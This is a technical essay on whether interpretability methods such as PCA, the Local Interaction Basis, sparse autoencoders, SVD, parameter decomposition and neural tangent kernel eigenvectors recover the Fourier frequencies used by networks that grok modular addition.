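Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no target function. It takes the activation vectors for all inputs, subtracts their mean and finds the direction along which they vary most, which is the first component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component.

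This procedure can mix frequencies when they have equal variance. Suppose four coordinates of a layer contain cos(θ₁a), sin(θ₁a), cos(θ₂a) and sin(θ₂a), where θ₁ and θ₂ belong to different frequencies. Over all values of a, each coordinate has a mean of zero and a variance of ½, and no two are correlated. The direction (1, 0, 0, 0) contains only the first frequency and has variance ½. The direction (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) gives

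0.6·cos(θ₁a) + 0.8·cos(θ₂a),

which has variance 0.36 × ½ + 0.64 × ½ = ½. PCA ranks directions by variance alone, so both are equally valid answers, as is every other direction in the four-dimensional space.

The cosine and sine directions of one frequency almost inevitably have nearly equal variance. If each neuron in a cluster computes cos(θa + φ) with its own phase φ, the variance along the cosine direction is proportional to the sum of cos²(φ) over the neurons, and the variance along the sine direction to the sum of sin²(φ). The difference between these sums is the sum of cos(2φ), which is close to zero when the phases cover the circle evenly, as He and colleagues found. This doesn't matter if we compare the planes spanned by each cosine and sine pair instead of the individual directions.

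PCA can mix two frequencies whose variances are tied, but an exact tie is unlikely in a trained network. It can also mix them when their variances are close, and how close they must be depends on how far the data depart from the ideal case. With a random 30% of the pairs at p=113, two waves that are uncorrelated over the full set have a typical covariance of about 0.007. The table shows the leading component when two waves, one from each of two frequencies, have this covariance. The wave from frequency 1 has variance 0.50.

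| Variance of the wave from frequency 2 | Share of frequency 1 in the leading component |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.49 | 79% |
| 0.48 | 91% |
| 0.45 | 98% |

In this calculation, a 4% gap between the variances is enough for a component to be 91% pure. PCA should therefore separate most frequencies in most networks and fail on the occasional pair with nearly equal variances.

The calculation assumes that the two frequencies' directions are at right angles. This holds for neuron clusters because they share no neurons, but the directions may not be at right angles in the residual stream. If their cosine similarity is 0.1 and the variances are 0.50 and 0.48, the leading component is only 60% pure, even when every input pair is included.

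PCA also relies on the frequencies having different variances, which is an incidental property of the network. If all neurons have equal weight sizes, as they nearly do in the network of He and colleagues, the variance of a frequency is proportional to the number of neurons in its cluster. PCA would then separate a cluster of 40 neurons from one of 50, but not two clusters of 46. It would not separate any of the frequencies in Gromov's ideal network, where they all have the same strength.

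Frequency mixing is visible in published training runs. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* is a public set of saved transformers at p=53 and p=113. A plot of their top two principal components does not show a circle, because the networks use several frequencies and none dominates. A circle appears only if both components belong to the same frequency. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues obtained clean discs and tori with PCA, but they first sorted the neurons by frequency and then applied PCA to one frequency cluster at a time.

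### How the Local Interaction Basis works

PCA ignores what the network does with its activations. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, proposed choosing directions by their effect on the next layer as well. At the last layer, their method uses ordinary PCA. It then works backwards through the network, constructing each layer's features from those of the layer after it:

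1. **Whitening.** Run PCA on the layer, drop directions with practically no variance, and divide each remaining component by its standard deviation. Every direction now has a variance of 1.
2. **Rotation.** For each input, compute the Jacobian J, which is the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to the whitened directions. Average JᵀJ over all inputs and rotate to its eigenvectors. These are the right singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked into one tall matrix, and the leading one is the direction in which a small change affects the next layer most.
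3. **Scaling.** Drop directions that have no effect, and multiply each of the others by its singular value, so that its size reflects its importance to the next layer.

This gives a list of features for every layer. Bushnaq and colleagues then draw an interaction graph, with features as nodes and edges between features in neighbouring layers. They compute the strength of each edge using integrated gradients, which multiplies the earlier feature's value by the average derivative of the later feature with respect to it as the earlier layer's activations grow from zero to their actual values. They take the root mean square of this product over the data. A clustering algorithm then groups the nodes into modules with many strong edges inside them and few between them.

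Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so PCA could no longer separate them. The Local Interaction Basis then uses the Jacobian to distinguish them. PCA compares the variances of two frequencies, while the Local Interaction Basis, if each frequency affects the next layer linearly, compares their standard deviations multiplied by their effects per unit of activation.

| Standard deviations | Effects per unit | Variances compared by PCA | Products compared by the Local Interaction Basis |
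|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 1 and 1 (tie) | 3 and 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 (tie) |

The method can therefore separate some frequencies that PCA mixes, but it can also mix two frequencies with very different variances if they are equally important to the next layer. In an ideal network with equally strong frequencies, it fails for the same reason as PCA.

In the layer just before the output weights, the Jacobian is the same for every input because the output weights are a linear map. The method's features in this layer are therefore exactly the principal components of the network's final scores. Its advantage there comes from applying PCA to those scores instead of to the layer's activations.

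### Results on five transformers

Bushnaq and colleagues trained five transformers at p=113 with the original architecture, changing only the random seed. Each network trained on 30% of the pairs for 60,000 passes and reached 100% accuracy on training and test pairs. They compared the two sets of directions in three places: after the embedding table, after the attention layer and just before the output weights.

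They measured a feature's purity by writing its value over all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves and recording the share of variance that the largest wave explained. The wave's phase was free, so two features rotated within a single plane would still count as pure. For each run, the table gives how many of the top ten features in each layer had a share above 90%.

| Method | Run 0 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total out of 150 |
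|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Interaction Basis | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 74 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 68 |

Run 4 accounts for the whole advantage. Without it, PCA leads by 63 to 61, and Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that their features are not clearly purer. The difference in run 4 comes from the layer after the embedding table. If two frequencies had nearly equal variance there, the Jacobian could separate them but PCA could not, which would produce this pattern. The counts alone are not enough to confirm this.

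With either method, roughly half of the features scored below 90%. This score can understate how well the methods separate frequencies, because it measures single waves rather than single frequencies. For example, the coordinate cos(θa) + cos(θb) of a Pizza disc contains only one frequency, but each of its two waves explains half the variance, so it scores 50% and fails the test. Rotating within the disc can't raise the score, because every direction in it contains a and b in equal parts. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that features near the output need not have a single frequency. A fairer score would add up the shares of all waves at the same frequency, and could only raise the number of features that pass.

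The Local Interaction Basis had a clearer advantage in leaving out directions that the network does not use. The researchers counted how many of the first 25 features after the attention layer in each run had incoming edges but no outgoing ones. They report around 14 such features out of 125 for PCA (their run-by-run list adds up to 15, including six from run 4) and 3 out of 125 for the Local Interaction Basis. None of these features was in the top ten, so they do not affect the purity counts.

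Bushnaq and colleagues describe the count as a rough measure, and the method's third step is designed to remove directions with no effect. Even so, the result shows that the residual stream contains leftover information that later layers do not use, and that the Jacobian can be used to identify much of it. PCA also returned many unused directions just before the output weights, where the new method returned none. They consider that difference somewhat trivial, because one could run PCA after the output weights instead.

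They also tested how sparse the interactions were by deleting edges, weakest first, for as long as accuracy stayed above 99.9%. They deleted an edge by setting the earlier feature to zero only when computing the later feature on that edge. Across the attention layer, their basis needed fewer edges than PCA in all five runs. Across the layer of neurons, it needed fewer in three runs and more in two. In run 0, it needed 133 edges across attention and 82 across the neurons. A variant that measured effects on the final layer instead of the next one needed nearly the same numbers in that run, 131 and 82.

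These edge counts show which of two bases has the sparser graph, but not how either graph compares with one drawn in the cosine and sine directions. This makes it difficult to draw conclusions about Fourier modes from the counts, because the sparser graph could still be far from the one that the known mechanism would produce.

The modules are the closest counterpart to the frequency clusters of the circuit account, because a module can include both waves of a frequency and span several layers. In one model, the modules mostly separated the frequencies, of which 49, 38 and 36 were the most important. Bushnaq and colleagues hand-picked this model as the simplest of the five and tuned the clustering algorithm's resolution for it. The modules in the other models were less clear, and they conclude that the clustering does not work reliably. Many individual features show the frequencies, but a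 person still has to recognise the waves to group those features into complete mechanisms.

### Tests of sparse autoencoders

PCA and the Local Interaction Basis return no more directions than the layer has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder can return many more. It is a small network that turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations z, most of which should be zero, and then reconstructs x as a weighted sum of feature directions. In its basic form, training minimises

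‖x − x′‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|,

where x′ is the reconstruction. The second term penalises total activation, which encourages the autoencoder to explain each input with few features.

No published study appears to have matched the features of a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder to the key frequencies of a grokked modular addition network. A transcoder is a related design that uses sparse features to predict a layer's output from its input. Two studies have applied sparse methods to modular addition for other purposes.

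Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained sparse autoencoders on a small network without attention as it learned addition modulo 53. They measured how many features the network effectively used. To do this, they calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and took the exponential of the entropy,

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

F is 4 when four features have equal shares, and 2.56 when their shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. F fell sharply when the network began to generalise. Over training, it had a correlation of 0.908 with the local learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity from singular learning theory.

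The count should drop if the network replaces a table of memorised answers with a few waves, but any other compact mechanism could also cause a drop. Bereska and colleagues found that the absolute count depends on the size of the autoencoder, so comparing it with the number of key modes would be a mistake.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studies crosscoders in a modular addition transformer and several language models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to reconstruct several layers at once. For each neuron, the paper measured a single feature's contribution to the input as a share of the absolute contributions of all features. In a small language model trained on children's stories, the largest feature's share averaged 30%. A training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92% with a 25% increase.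 In the modular addition transformer, reconstruction broke down once the share passed 60%.

This limit fits what is known about the neurons. A neuron that adds a wave in a to an equally large wave in b cannot get most of its input from one feature, unless that feature already combines the two. The measurement describes how contributions are distributed at each neuron but does not identify the features' frequencies.

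### Why sparsity gives little guidance here

There is also a theoretical reason, based on the training objective, to doubt that a sparse autoencoder would return Fourier modes.

Sparse autoencoders are suited to features that are absent from most inputs, but a Fourier mode is present in almost all of them. When p is an odd prime, cos(2πka/p) is never zero at any input number a, and sin(2πka/p) is zero only at a=0. Feature activations in the usual design cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features for each wave, one for its positive half and one for its negative half, each active on about half of the numbers.

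Suppose an embedding table contains five frequencies, each placing the numbers on a circle of radius 1. An autoencoder can reconstruct the table exactly in several ways, shown here for p=113 with all feature directions scaled to length 1.

| Features | Number of features | Active for each number | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative halves of each wave | 20 | Up to 10 | 6.37 |
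| One for each number on each circle | 565 | 5 | 5.00 |
| One for each number | 113 | 1 | 2.24 |

The lookup-table code has the lowest penalty. No exact reconstruction can have a penalty below √5, or 2.24, because each number's vector has that length and the length of a sum of vectors is never greater than the sum of their lengths. At equal accuracy, the wave features have almost three times the penalty.

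The lookup features would reconstruct the activations faithfully but would not separate the frequencies. Each feature is active for a single number, so its variance as a function of the input is split equally among all 56 frequencies, at 1.8% each. Its direction in activation space contains only the five key frequencies, but again in equal parts. The same argument applies after the neurons, where an autoencoder could use one feature for each possible answer.

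Experiments on other tasks give the argument some indirect support. Bereska and colleagues studied transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, and compressed their activations into progressively fewer dimensions. As the dimensions shrank, performance collapsed, and the effective number of features never exceeded the number of dimensions. They suggest that this is because algorithmic tasks keep features active on most inputs, while networks can store more features than dimensions only when features are rarely active. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, argue more generally that each autoencoder design detects only the concepts that fit its built-in assumptions.

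Circles cause a separate difficulty. A comment on the post *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* points out that an autoencoder's training data don't reveal which basis an experimenter chose for a plane. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* says that the interesting fact about a circle is the order of the points on it. A list of independent features omits this order, although one could recover it from the angles between the features' directions.

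In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues clustered the feature directions of sparse autoencoders trained on language models and examined what each cluster reconstructed. They found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. Clustering could also separate the frequencies in modular addition if the autoencoder used separate features for each circle, as in the second row of the table. It would not separate the frequencies of the lookup code, because each direction in that code belongs equally to all five circles.

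Real autoencoders may not behave as the argument predicts, because training does not always reach the lowest penalty, trained networks have frequencies of unequal strength, and an autoencoder with fewer than 113 features is too small for the complete lookup code. One could test the prediction by training autoencoders with 50 and 500 features on the embedding table of one grokked network. If the argument is right, the larger autoencoder's features should respond to individual numbers and carry little information about frequency, while the smaller autoencoder would have to use another code, perhaps one based on waves.

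## Do decompositions of the weights separate the frequencies?

A Fourier transform rewrites a network's weights as a sum of waves that the researcher supplies. Singular value decomposition and methods that learn parameter components find the pieces without being given them. Only methods of this second kind can show that someone who did not know the mechanism could discover the frequencies in the weights.

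### Fourier transforms of the weights

In a hidden-layer network at p=113, each neuron has 113 output weights, one for each answer c. Any 113 numbers, even random ones, can be written as a constant plus 112 waves in c, so only the number of waves needed to account for most of the weights can be informative.

Gromov's measure of this is the inverse participation ratio. For a neuron whose waves have coefficients w₁, …, w_D, it is

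IPR = Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)².

The ratio is 1 if only one coefficient is nonzero, and 1/n if n coefficients have equal size and the rest are zero. *Grokking vs. Learning* uses it to compare two ways of training a network with 512 neurons. Multiplying the initial weights by a large factor made the network grok, while a small factor made it learn steadily, with test accuracy rising soon after training accuracy. The mean ratio was 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning. The paper takes a value near one half to mean that each neuron carries the sine and cosine of one frequency, and concludes that both kinds of training produce the same features.

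The table gives the ratio for several kinds of weight list at p=113, using real sines and cosines.

| Weights of one neuron | IPR |
|---|---|
| One frequency, aligned with the cosine | 1.00 |
| One frequency, phase of 45 degrees | 0.50 |
| One frequency, averaged over all phases | 0.75 |
| Two frequencies of equal strength, both aligned with the cosine | 0.50 |
| Random numbers | 0.03 |
| A single nonzero weight, as in a lookup table | 0.01 |

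Both reported means are far above the values for random weights and a lookup table, so they are good evidence of waves. They are weaker evidence of one frequency per neuron, because a neuron with two frequencies can also score 0.50. The ratio also depends on the phase, which is arbitrary. Adding the squares of the sine and cosine coefficients at each frequency before computing the ratio would remove the ambiguity, because every neuron with a single frequency would then score 1.

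The paper also measured how much of each network it could prune by setting the smallest weights in each layer to zero. In the most compressible networks, removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy by only 5%. The mean ratio in these networks was almost ten times lower, which the paper interprets as a breakdown of the Fourier representation. But the mean counts every neuron equally, however small its weights, and these networks had ten times the usual weight decay. If 90% of the neurons had shrunk to noise, the mean would fall to about 0.07 even if the other 10% still scored 0.50. Weighting each neuron by the size of its weights would show which explanation is right.

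*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes the pattern in individual neurons. Its running example is a network with 1,024 neurons that learns addition modulo 15 from all the input pairs. During training, each neuron's two lists of input weights and its list of output weights lose all but one frequency. The neurons are spread evenly over the seven available frequencies, which would give each frequency about 146 neurons. In a network like this, the unrotated neurons already separate the frequencies, and the Fourier transform only identifies which frequency each neuron has.

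A match with the Fourier basis is less informative when it is measured on the whole computation. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) studies networks at p=97 whose only nonlinear step multiplies two linear functions of the input. For each answer, a 97 × 97 matrix describes how a and b combine to produce that answer's score. The paper takes the two-dimensional Fourier transform of this matrix, converts the squared coefficients to shares of their total, and computes the entropy of those shares. For perfect addition the entropy is ln 97, or 4.57, because 97 of the coefficients have equal shares and the rest are zero.

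A perfect lookup table would have the same entropy, because its matrix has a 1 wherever a+b equals c and a 0 everywhere else. A network that uses five equally strong frequencies would fall below the target entropy even if every answer is right, because its 10 coefficients give only ln 10 (2.30). The measure therefore compares the network's function with ideal addition and does not identify the network's parts.

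In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani add a training penalty on the absolute values of the Fourier coefficients of the input and output tables. They report that training is up to three times faster and avoids the delay of grokking. Because the penalty rewards a sparse spectrum, these networks cannot show that training would find waves without the penalty.

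### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix W as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the u vectors are orthonormal, the v vectors are orthonormal, and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. Each term is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. A frequency has a cosine and a sine, so it should take up two terms.

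Rangamani applied this decomposition to the four weight matrices of the recurrent network with six key frequencies. For each matrix, he found how many leading terms the network needs to keep its accuracy at 100%.

| Matrix | Terms needed | Share of the sum of singular values | One frequency per pair of terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input table | 12 | 85.4% | No |
| Input to state | 12 | 91.4% | No |
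| State to state | 32 | 89.4% | No |
| Output weights | 12 | 95.5% | Yes |

When Rangamani kept only the remaining terms, accuracy dropped to chance. The count of 12 is twice the number of frequencies, and this ratio also held in further runs with six to eight frequencies. It did not hold for the state-to-state matrix, which needed 32 terms.

In the output weights, the 12 terms form six consecutive pairs, and a different frequency dominates each pair. Rangamani also projected the network's final state onto these directions and fitted waves in a+b to the result, with relative errors between 0.3% and 1.7%. Singular value decomposition therefore recovered the frequencies of this layer without any information about waves. The match was less clean in some other runs, where each term combined a few frequencies.

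The input table is different. Its leading term is approximately

0.65·sin(θ₄₇n) + 0.4·cos(θ₄₇n) + 0.5·cos(θ₂₉n),

where θ₄₇ and θ₂₉ are the angles per step at frequencies 47 and 29. Frequency 47 accounts for 70% of the power in these three waves and frequency 29 for 30%. The other terms, and those of the two matrices that update the state, mix frequencies in a similar way.

Different waves are exactly orthogonal over the 113 input numbers, so the mixing in the input table must come from the waves' state vectors. If two waves have state vectors of length 1 and 0.95 with a cosine similarity of 0.1, the leading singular term is 73% one wave and 27% the other, close to the mixture Rangamani found. PCA can also mix frequencies that are close in strength.

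Frequencies of similar strength are common. The transformer that 575-lab published at p=113 has four main frequencies, each with 17% to 27% of the power. Its eight leading singular values are 6.19, 6.00, 5.63, 5.43, 5.18, 4.85, 4.73 and 4.63, with no clear gaps between one frequency and the next. Projecting the table onto each frequency's plane shows four separate circles, which do not appear in a plot of the top two components.

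In a singular value decomposition, the number of large singular values gives the number of key frequencies, and the leading terms together approximately span the subspace those frequencies occupy. Dividing that subspace into individual frequencies requires either well-separated singular values or the Fourier basis.

### Learned parameter components

Parameter components are sets of weights, each with the same shape as the whole network, that add up to the network's weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method for learning them, called Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. It trains the components to meet three objectives:

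1. **Faithfulness.** The components must sum to the original weights. The loss is the mean squared difference.
2. **Minimality.** The network should need few components for any one input. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keeps the k most important ones, and runs the network with only their sum. The loss measures how far the output moves from the original.
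3. **Simplicity.** Each active component should have low rank and occupy few layers. The loss adds up a fractional power of the singular values of its matrices, which approximates counting their ranks.

Components that span many layers take up a lot of memory, and the results depend heavily on the choice of k. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these components with rank-one pieces called subcomponents, each confined to one matrix. For every input, a small network predicts each subcomponent's importance g, between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A separate penalty pushes every g towards 0. It must therefore be possible to remove any combination of subcomponents with an importance of 0, wholly or in part, without changing the output. Researchers then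 group subcomponents that are active on the same inputs into full components.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) made this test harder. As well as using random removals, its adversarial version searches for the combination of permitted removals that damages the output most. It also penalises subcomponents that are active on many inputs. The paper calls this a frequency penalty, but it is unrelated to Fourier frequencies.

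These methods seem well suited to modular addition because they can return multidimensional parts. Lee Sharkey, who co-developed all three, gave the days of the week as an example in *41* (2025), an episode of the AXRP podcast. Language models place the days on a circle, which he said is easier to describe as one two-dimensional object than as seven separate directions. A frequency plane is the same kind of object, so we might hope for a single rank-two component per frequency.

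### What the objectives favour on this task

The objectives used to decompose the weights probably do not favour separating the frequencies. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not to the same extent. In modular addition, the network uses waves of every key frequency on almost every input pair, so splitting the weights by frequency does not reduce the number of active components.

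The table compares four exact decompositions of the input weight matrix that multiplies the one-hot code for a. The network has p=113, 512 ReLU neurons and five frequencies.

| Pieces | Number of pieces | Rank of each | Active for one value of a | Total active rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| One per frequency | 5 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| One per neuron | 512 | 1 | About 256 | About 256 |
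| One per input number | 113 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Splitting by frequency gives the same total active rank as not splitting, but uses more components. Splitting by input number is better on every criterion except the total number of components, which none of the three methods penalises directly. When a is 17, the network multiplies the column for 17 by 1 and the other 112 columns by 0. Removing any combination of those 112 columns leaves the output unchanged, so even an adversarial search would find no combination that changes it. The extra penalty in the adversarial version also favours this solution, because each component is active for only one of the 113 values of a.

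These methods should therefore return one component per input number in a matrix that multiplies one-hot inputs directly, if they are allowed at least p components for each input. Braun and colleagues obtained a similar result, one component per input feature, in a toy network that compresses and reconstructs inputs consisting mostly of zeros. That result was correct because each feature in the toy network is a separate mechanism. In modular addition, one component per input number would reproduce the input coding and miss the frequencies.

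The argument is different in later layers. The output weights of the same network read 10 directions, and the 113 possible sums correspond to 113 points in that space. At most 10 of these points can be at right angles to one another, so a subcomponent for one sum would also respond to most others. In the comments on *paper stochastic parameter decomposition*, a defender of the method says it will leave a matrix whole if the network uses that matrix as one linear map for all inputs. If the matrix is followed by a nonlinearity that is not always switched on, the method will usually split it. No neurons follow the output weights, so the method may well leave them whole.

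A decomposition would still have to write this matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, and many different sets of subcomponents give the same sum. The importance penalty favors sets whose subcomponents often have activations close to zero, since removing a subcomponent on those inputs has little effect. The next table gives the share of input pairs on which a subcomponent's activation is less than a fifth of its root mean square. A Clock's waves have constant strength, while a Pizza's waves weaken at certain values of a−b.

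| Network | Single wave | Equal mixture of five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 9% | About 15% |
| Pizza | 19% | About 16% |

The penalty would slightly favour mixtures in a Clock, because a cosine is rarely near zero, and clean waves in a Pizza. The two waves of one frequency also weaken on the same pairs in a Pizza, which could help researchers group them. The decomposition's random starting point could easily outweigh these small differences, but the calculation suggests that the outcome could depend on the network's geometry.

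The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, illustrated the underlying problem with a car. Its steering wheel and speedometer are both in use whenever it is moving, so a description that treats them as one component is no longer than one that treats them as two. Sharkey replied that the answer depends on which function of the car one wants to explain, and agreed that the method needs inputs that distinguish the parts. No such inputs can be added in modular addition, because the p² pairs are the only possible inputs.

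A decomposition that only has to preserve the network's outputs might also wrongly mark some frequencies as unimportant, although the network uses them to increase the right answer's lead over the other answers. Rangamani could remove two of six frequencies without causing a single mistake. How often a decomposition makes this error would depend on how strongly the loss penalises small changes in the output probabilities.

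None of the three methods appears to have been applied to modular addition in published work, so these predictions are untested. None of the toy networks that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey decomposed was trained on modular addition. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended the stochastic method to transformers and recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model that copies repeated patterns, but that circuit does not involve Fourier modes.

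A simple experiment would be to decompose the input weights of a trained network into at least 2p subcomponents, p for each input, and plot each one's importance against a and b. If the prediction is right, each plot will have a single spike. A wave-like subcomponent would be important for almost every number. Researchers would also have to choose the settings without using the known frequencies. Sharkey said that his team had searched for values of k that recovered the known mechanisms of their toy models, and doing the same here would let the known frequencies influence the result.

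A network trained on several operations might be a better test. If addition and another operation used different frequencies, some components would be inactive on some inputs, and the objectives would reward separating them. Dalal and colleagues trained networks of this general kind, but used them to study the geometry of the input table.

### Learning coefficients and the number of frequencies

Another approach is to measure how many independent constraints a solution places on the weights. If each frequency were a separate mechanism that the network needed, more frequencies should mean more constraints. The learning coefficient λ, from singular learning theory, measures the number of constraints through the volume of good solutions. Among the weights near a trained solution, the share with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. When d parameters each have to be close to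 a fixed value, λ is d/2.

Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob estimated λ for modular addition networks in a 2023 project, *investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. They sampled weights around each trained solution by adding noise to gradient descent. The estimate grew linearly with p for networks that generalised and roughly with p² for networks that memorised a random operation. Up to p=25, the estimate for the memorising networks almost equalled the number of memorised examples plus a constant.

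The number of frequencies made little difference to the learning coefficient, λ. At the largest prime tested, training runs produced between four and seven circles in the input table, each with its own frequency, yet the values of λ were all within about 10% of each other. If λ were proportional to the number of frequencies, it would have been 75% higher with seven frequencies than with four.

Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that this happens because the frequencies can partly replace one another. A simplified case illustrates this with two parameters, x and y, which each measure how far one frequency's weights are from a working solution.

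| Requirement | Loss | Share of weights with loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one frequency exists | x² | ε^½ | ½ |
| Both frequencies must work | x² + y² | Proportional to ε | 1 |
| Either frequency is enough | x²y² | ε^½ · (1 + ½ln(1/ε)) | ½ |

Adding a replaceable frequency leaves λ unchanged, because the logarithm in the last row grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε. The measured values were about twice the theoretical value for a single frequency. Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that the networks may need at least two working frequencies to count as good solutions.

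This explanation fits the recurrent network, which made no errors after losing two frequencies. It fits the original transformer less well, because removing any of its key frequencies raised the loss considerably. Panickssery and Vaintrob note that networks with several frequencies have a much lower loss than the simplified picture implies. They expect λ to be independent of the number of frequencies only under moderate regularisation, and to grow with that number under strong regularisation.

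Two networks with different numbers of frequencies can have almost the same learning coefficient, so a researcher cannot use it to decide how many components to look for. The number of large singular values in the output weights would distinguish the two networks. In its modular addition runs, *Grokking vs. Learning* also found that the learning coefficient did not predict how far a network could be pruned.

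## Do eigenmodes of the tangent kernel match the Fourier modes?

The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) captures how small changes in the parameters affect the outputs, whereas weight decompositions split the parameters themselves. Its eigenvectors are functions of the input pairs, so one can compare them directly with Fourier modes. Lin made this comparison for a hidden-layer network and a transformer in a study that first appeared in October 2025 and was revised in May 2026.

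### How the kernel compares two inputs

For an input x, the network produces one output fᵢ(x) for each possible answer i. The kernel is

Kᵢⱼ(x, x′) = Σ_μ (∂fᵢ(x)/∂W_μ) · (∂fⱼ(x′)/∂W_μ),

where the sum runs over all the weights W_μ. It is the inner product of two gradients. If a training step moves the weights a small distance along the gradient of output j at x′, output i at x changes in proportion to Kᵢⱼ(x, x′). A large entry means that learning about one input strongly affects the answer for the other.

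The model f(x) = w₁x + w₂x², for example, has two weights. Its gradient with respect to them at input x is (x, x²), so K(x, x′) = xx′ + x²x′². The kernel is 6 between the inputs 1 and 2, and 2 between the inputs 1 and −2. A step along the gradient at 2 therefore raises the output at 1 three times as much as the same step along the gradient at −2. The gradients in this model do not depend on the weights, so the kernel stays the same throughout training. In a neural network, the gradients do depend on the weights, so the kernel can change. The "empirical" kernel is the one computed at the network's actual weights.

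At p=29, there are 841 input pairs and 29 answers, so the complete kernel has 841² × 29² entries, or about 595 million. Computing its eigenvectors requires turning it into an ordinary square matrix. The per-class form sets i and j to the same answer, which leaves one 841 × 841 matrix per answer, with eigenvectors that have one entry per input pair. Lin uses this form for modular addition and averages over the answers. The flattened form keeps all pairs of answers in a single matrix with 24,389 rows. Its eigenvectors have one entry for each input pair and answer, which makes them harder to compare with functions of a and b.

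The layerwise kernel sums over the weights of one layer only. In the small example, keeping only w₁ gives kernel values of 2 and −2, and keeping only w₂ gives 4 and 4. The layerwise kernels add up to the full kernel, so a layer with much larger gradients than the others dominates the total.

### Why an eigenvector is a candidate feature

Suppose the kernel stayed constant while a network trained on squared error. The network's errors on the training inputs form a vector, which is a weighted sum of the kernel's eigenvectors. Each training step would multiply the part along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue and η is the step size. With a step size of 0.1, ten steps would reduce that part to 0.1% of its original size if the eigenvalue is 5, but only to 60% if it is 0.5. The leading eigenvectors are therefore the patterns over the inputs that the network can learn fastest, so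 it seems reasonable to look for its features among them.

The kernel does stay nearly constant in networks that are much wider than they are deep, if their starting weights have a suitable scale. Theorists have proved that such a network, trained by gradient descent on squared error, ends up with approximately the function

f(x) = Σ K(x, x_α) (K⁻¹)_αβ y_β,

where the sum runs over pairs of training inputs x_α and x_β, and y_β is the correct output for x_β. This is ordinary kernel regression, with the kernel taken from the untrained network.

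The modular addition networks are outside this regime because they have a few hundred neurons, their optimiser shrinks the weights, and their hidden features change considerably before the networks generalise. The method therefore relies on the empirical NTK hypothesis, a conjecture that the formula can still describe a trained network if it uses the kernel computed at the end of training. Researchers have found support for this conjecture in some networks but do not know in general when it holds. One could test it on a grokked network by applying the formula to the training pairs and counting how many test pairs it predicts correctly.

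The conjecture is a reason to look at the eigenvectors, but the leading ones could match the Fourier modes even if kernel regression predicted the network's answers badly.

### Two blocks of 56 eigenvectors

Lin's hidden-layer network has 512 neurons with squared activations and learned addition modulo 29 with a squared-error loss. After 500 epochs, the sorted eigenvalues of its kernel drop sharply twice, each time at the end of a block of 56 eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues. A single leading eigenvector, separate from these blocks, has a much larger eigenvalue.

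A complete mode family at p=29 has 28 dimensions, so each block has room for exactly two families. The table gives overlap scores, out of a maximum of 28, for two of the four families.

| Block | a family | Sum family | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27.54 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| Second | 0.27 | 26.53 | 1.80 |

The first block also overlaps strongly with the b family, and the second with the difference family. The single leading eigenvector is probably the constant function. If so, the top 113 eigenvectors nearly span the four families and the constant. The waves that mix a and b at unequal frequencies rank lower.

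Lin repeated the spectrum measurement at p=19, 23 and 31, and again found two blocks of 2(p−1) eigenvectors each (36, 44 and 60, respectively). The first block comes mainly from the first layer's weights and is present before training, as the next section explains. The second is clearest when the kernel includes both layers, and it appears at about the time the network generalises.

All of these tests are on complete families, because the hidden-layer network uses every frequency. High scores on them do not show that the network works with waves, and neither do the block sizes, since any basis for the mean-zero functions of a and of b would have 2(p−1) members.

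The unequal-frequency waves' low position in the eigenvalue ranking is better evidence. Suppose a neuron's weights for a had frequency 3 and its weights for b had frequency 5. Squaring their sum would produce waves in 3a+5b and 3a−5b. The part of the kernel that comes from the output weights compares the hidden activations of different inputs, so a network with many such neurons should have large eigenvalues for these waves. The observed spectrum fits neurons that use the same frequency for both inputs, as Gromov's do.

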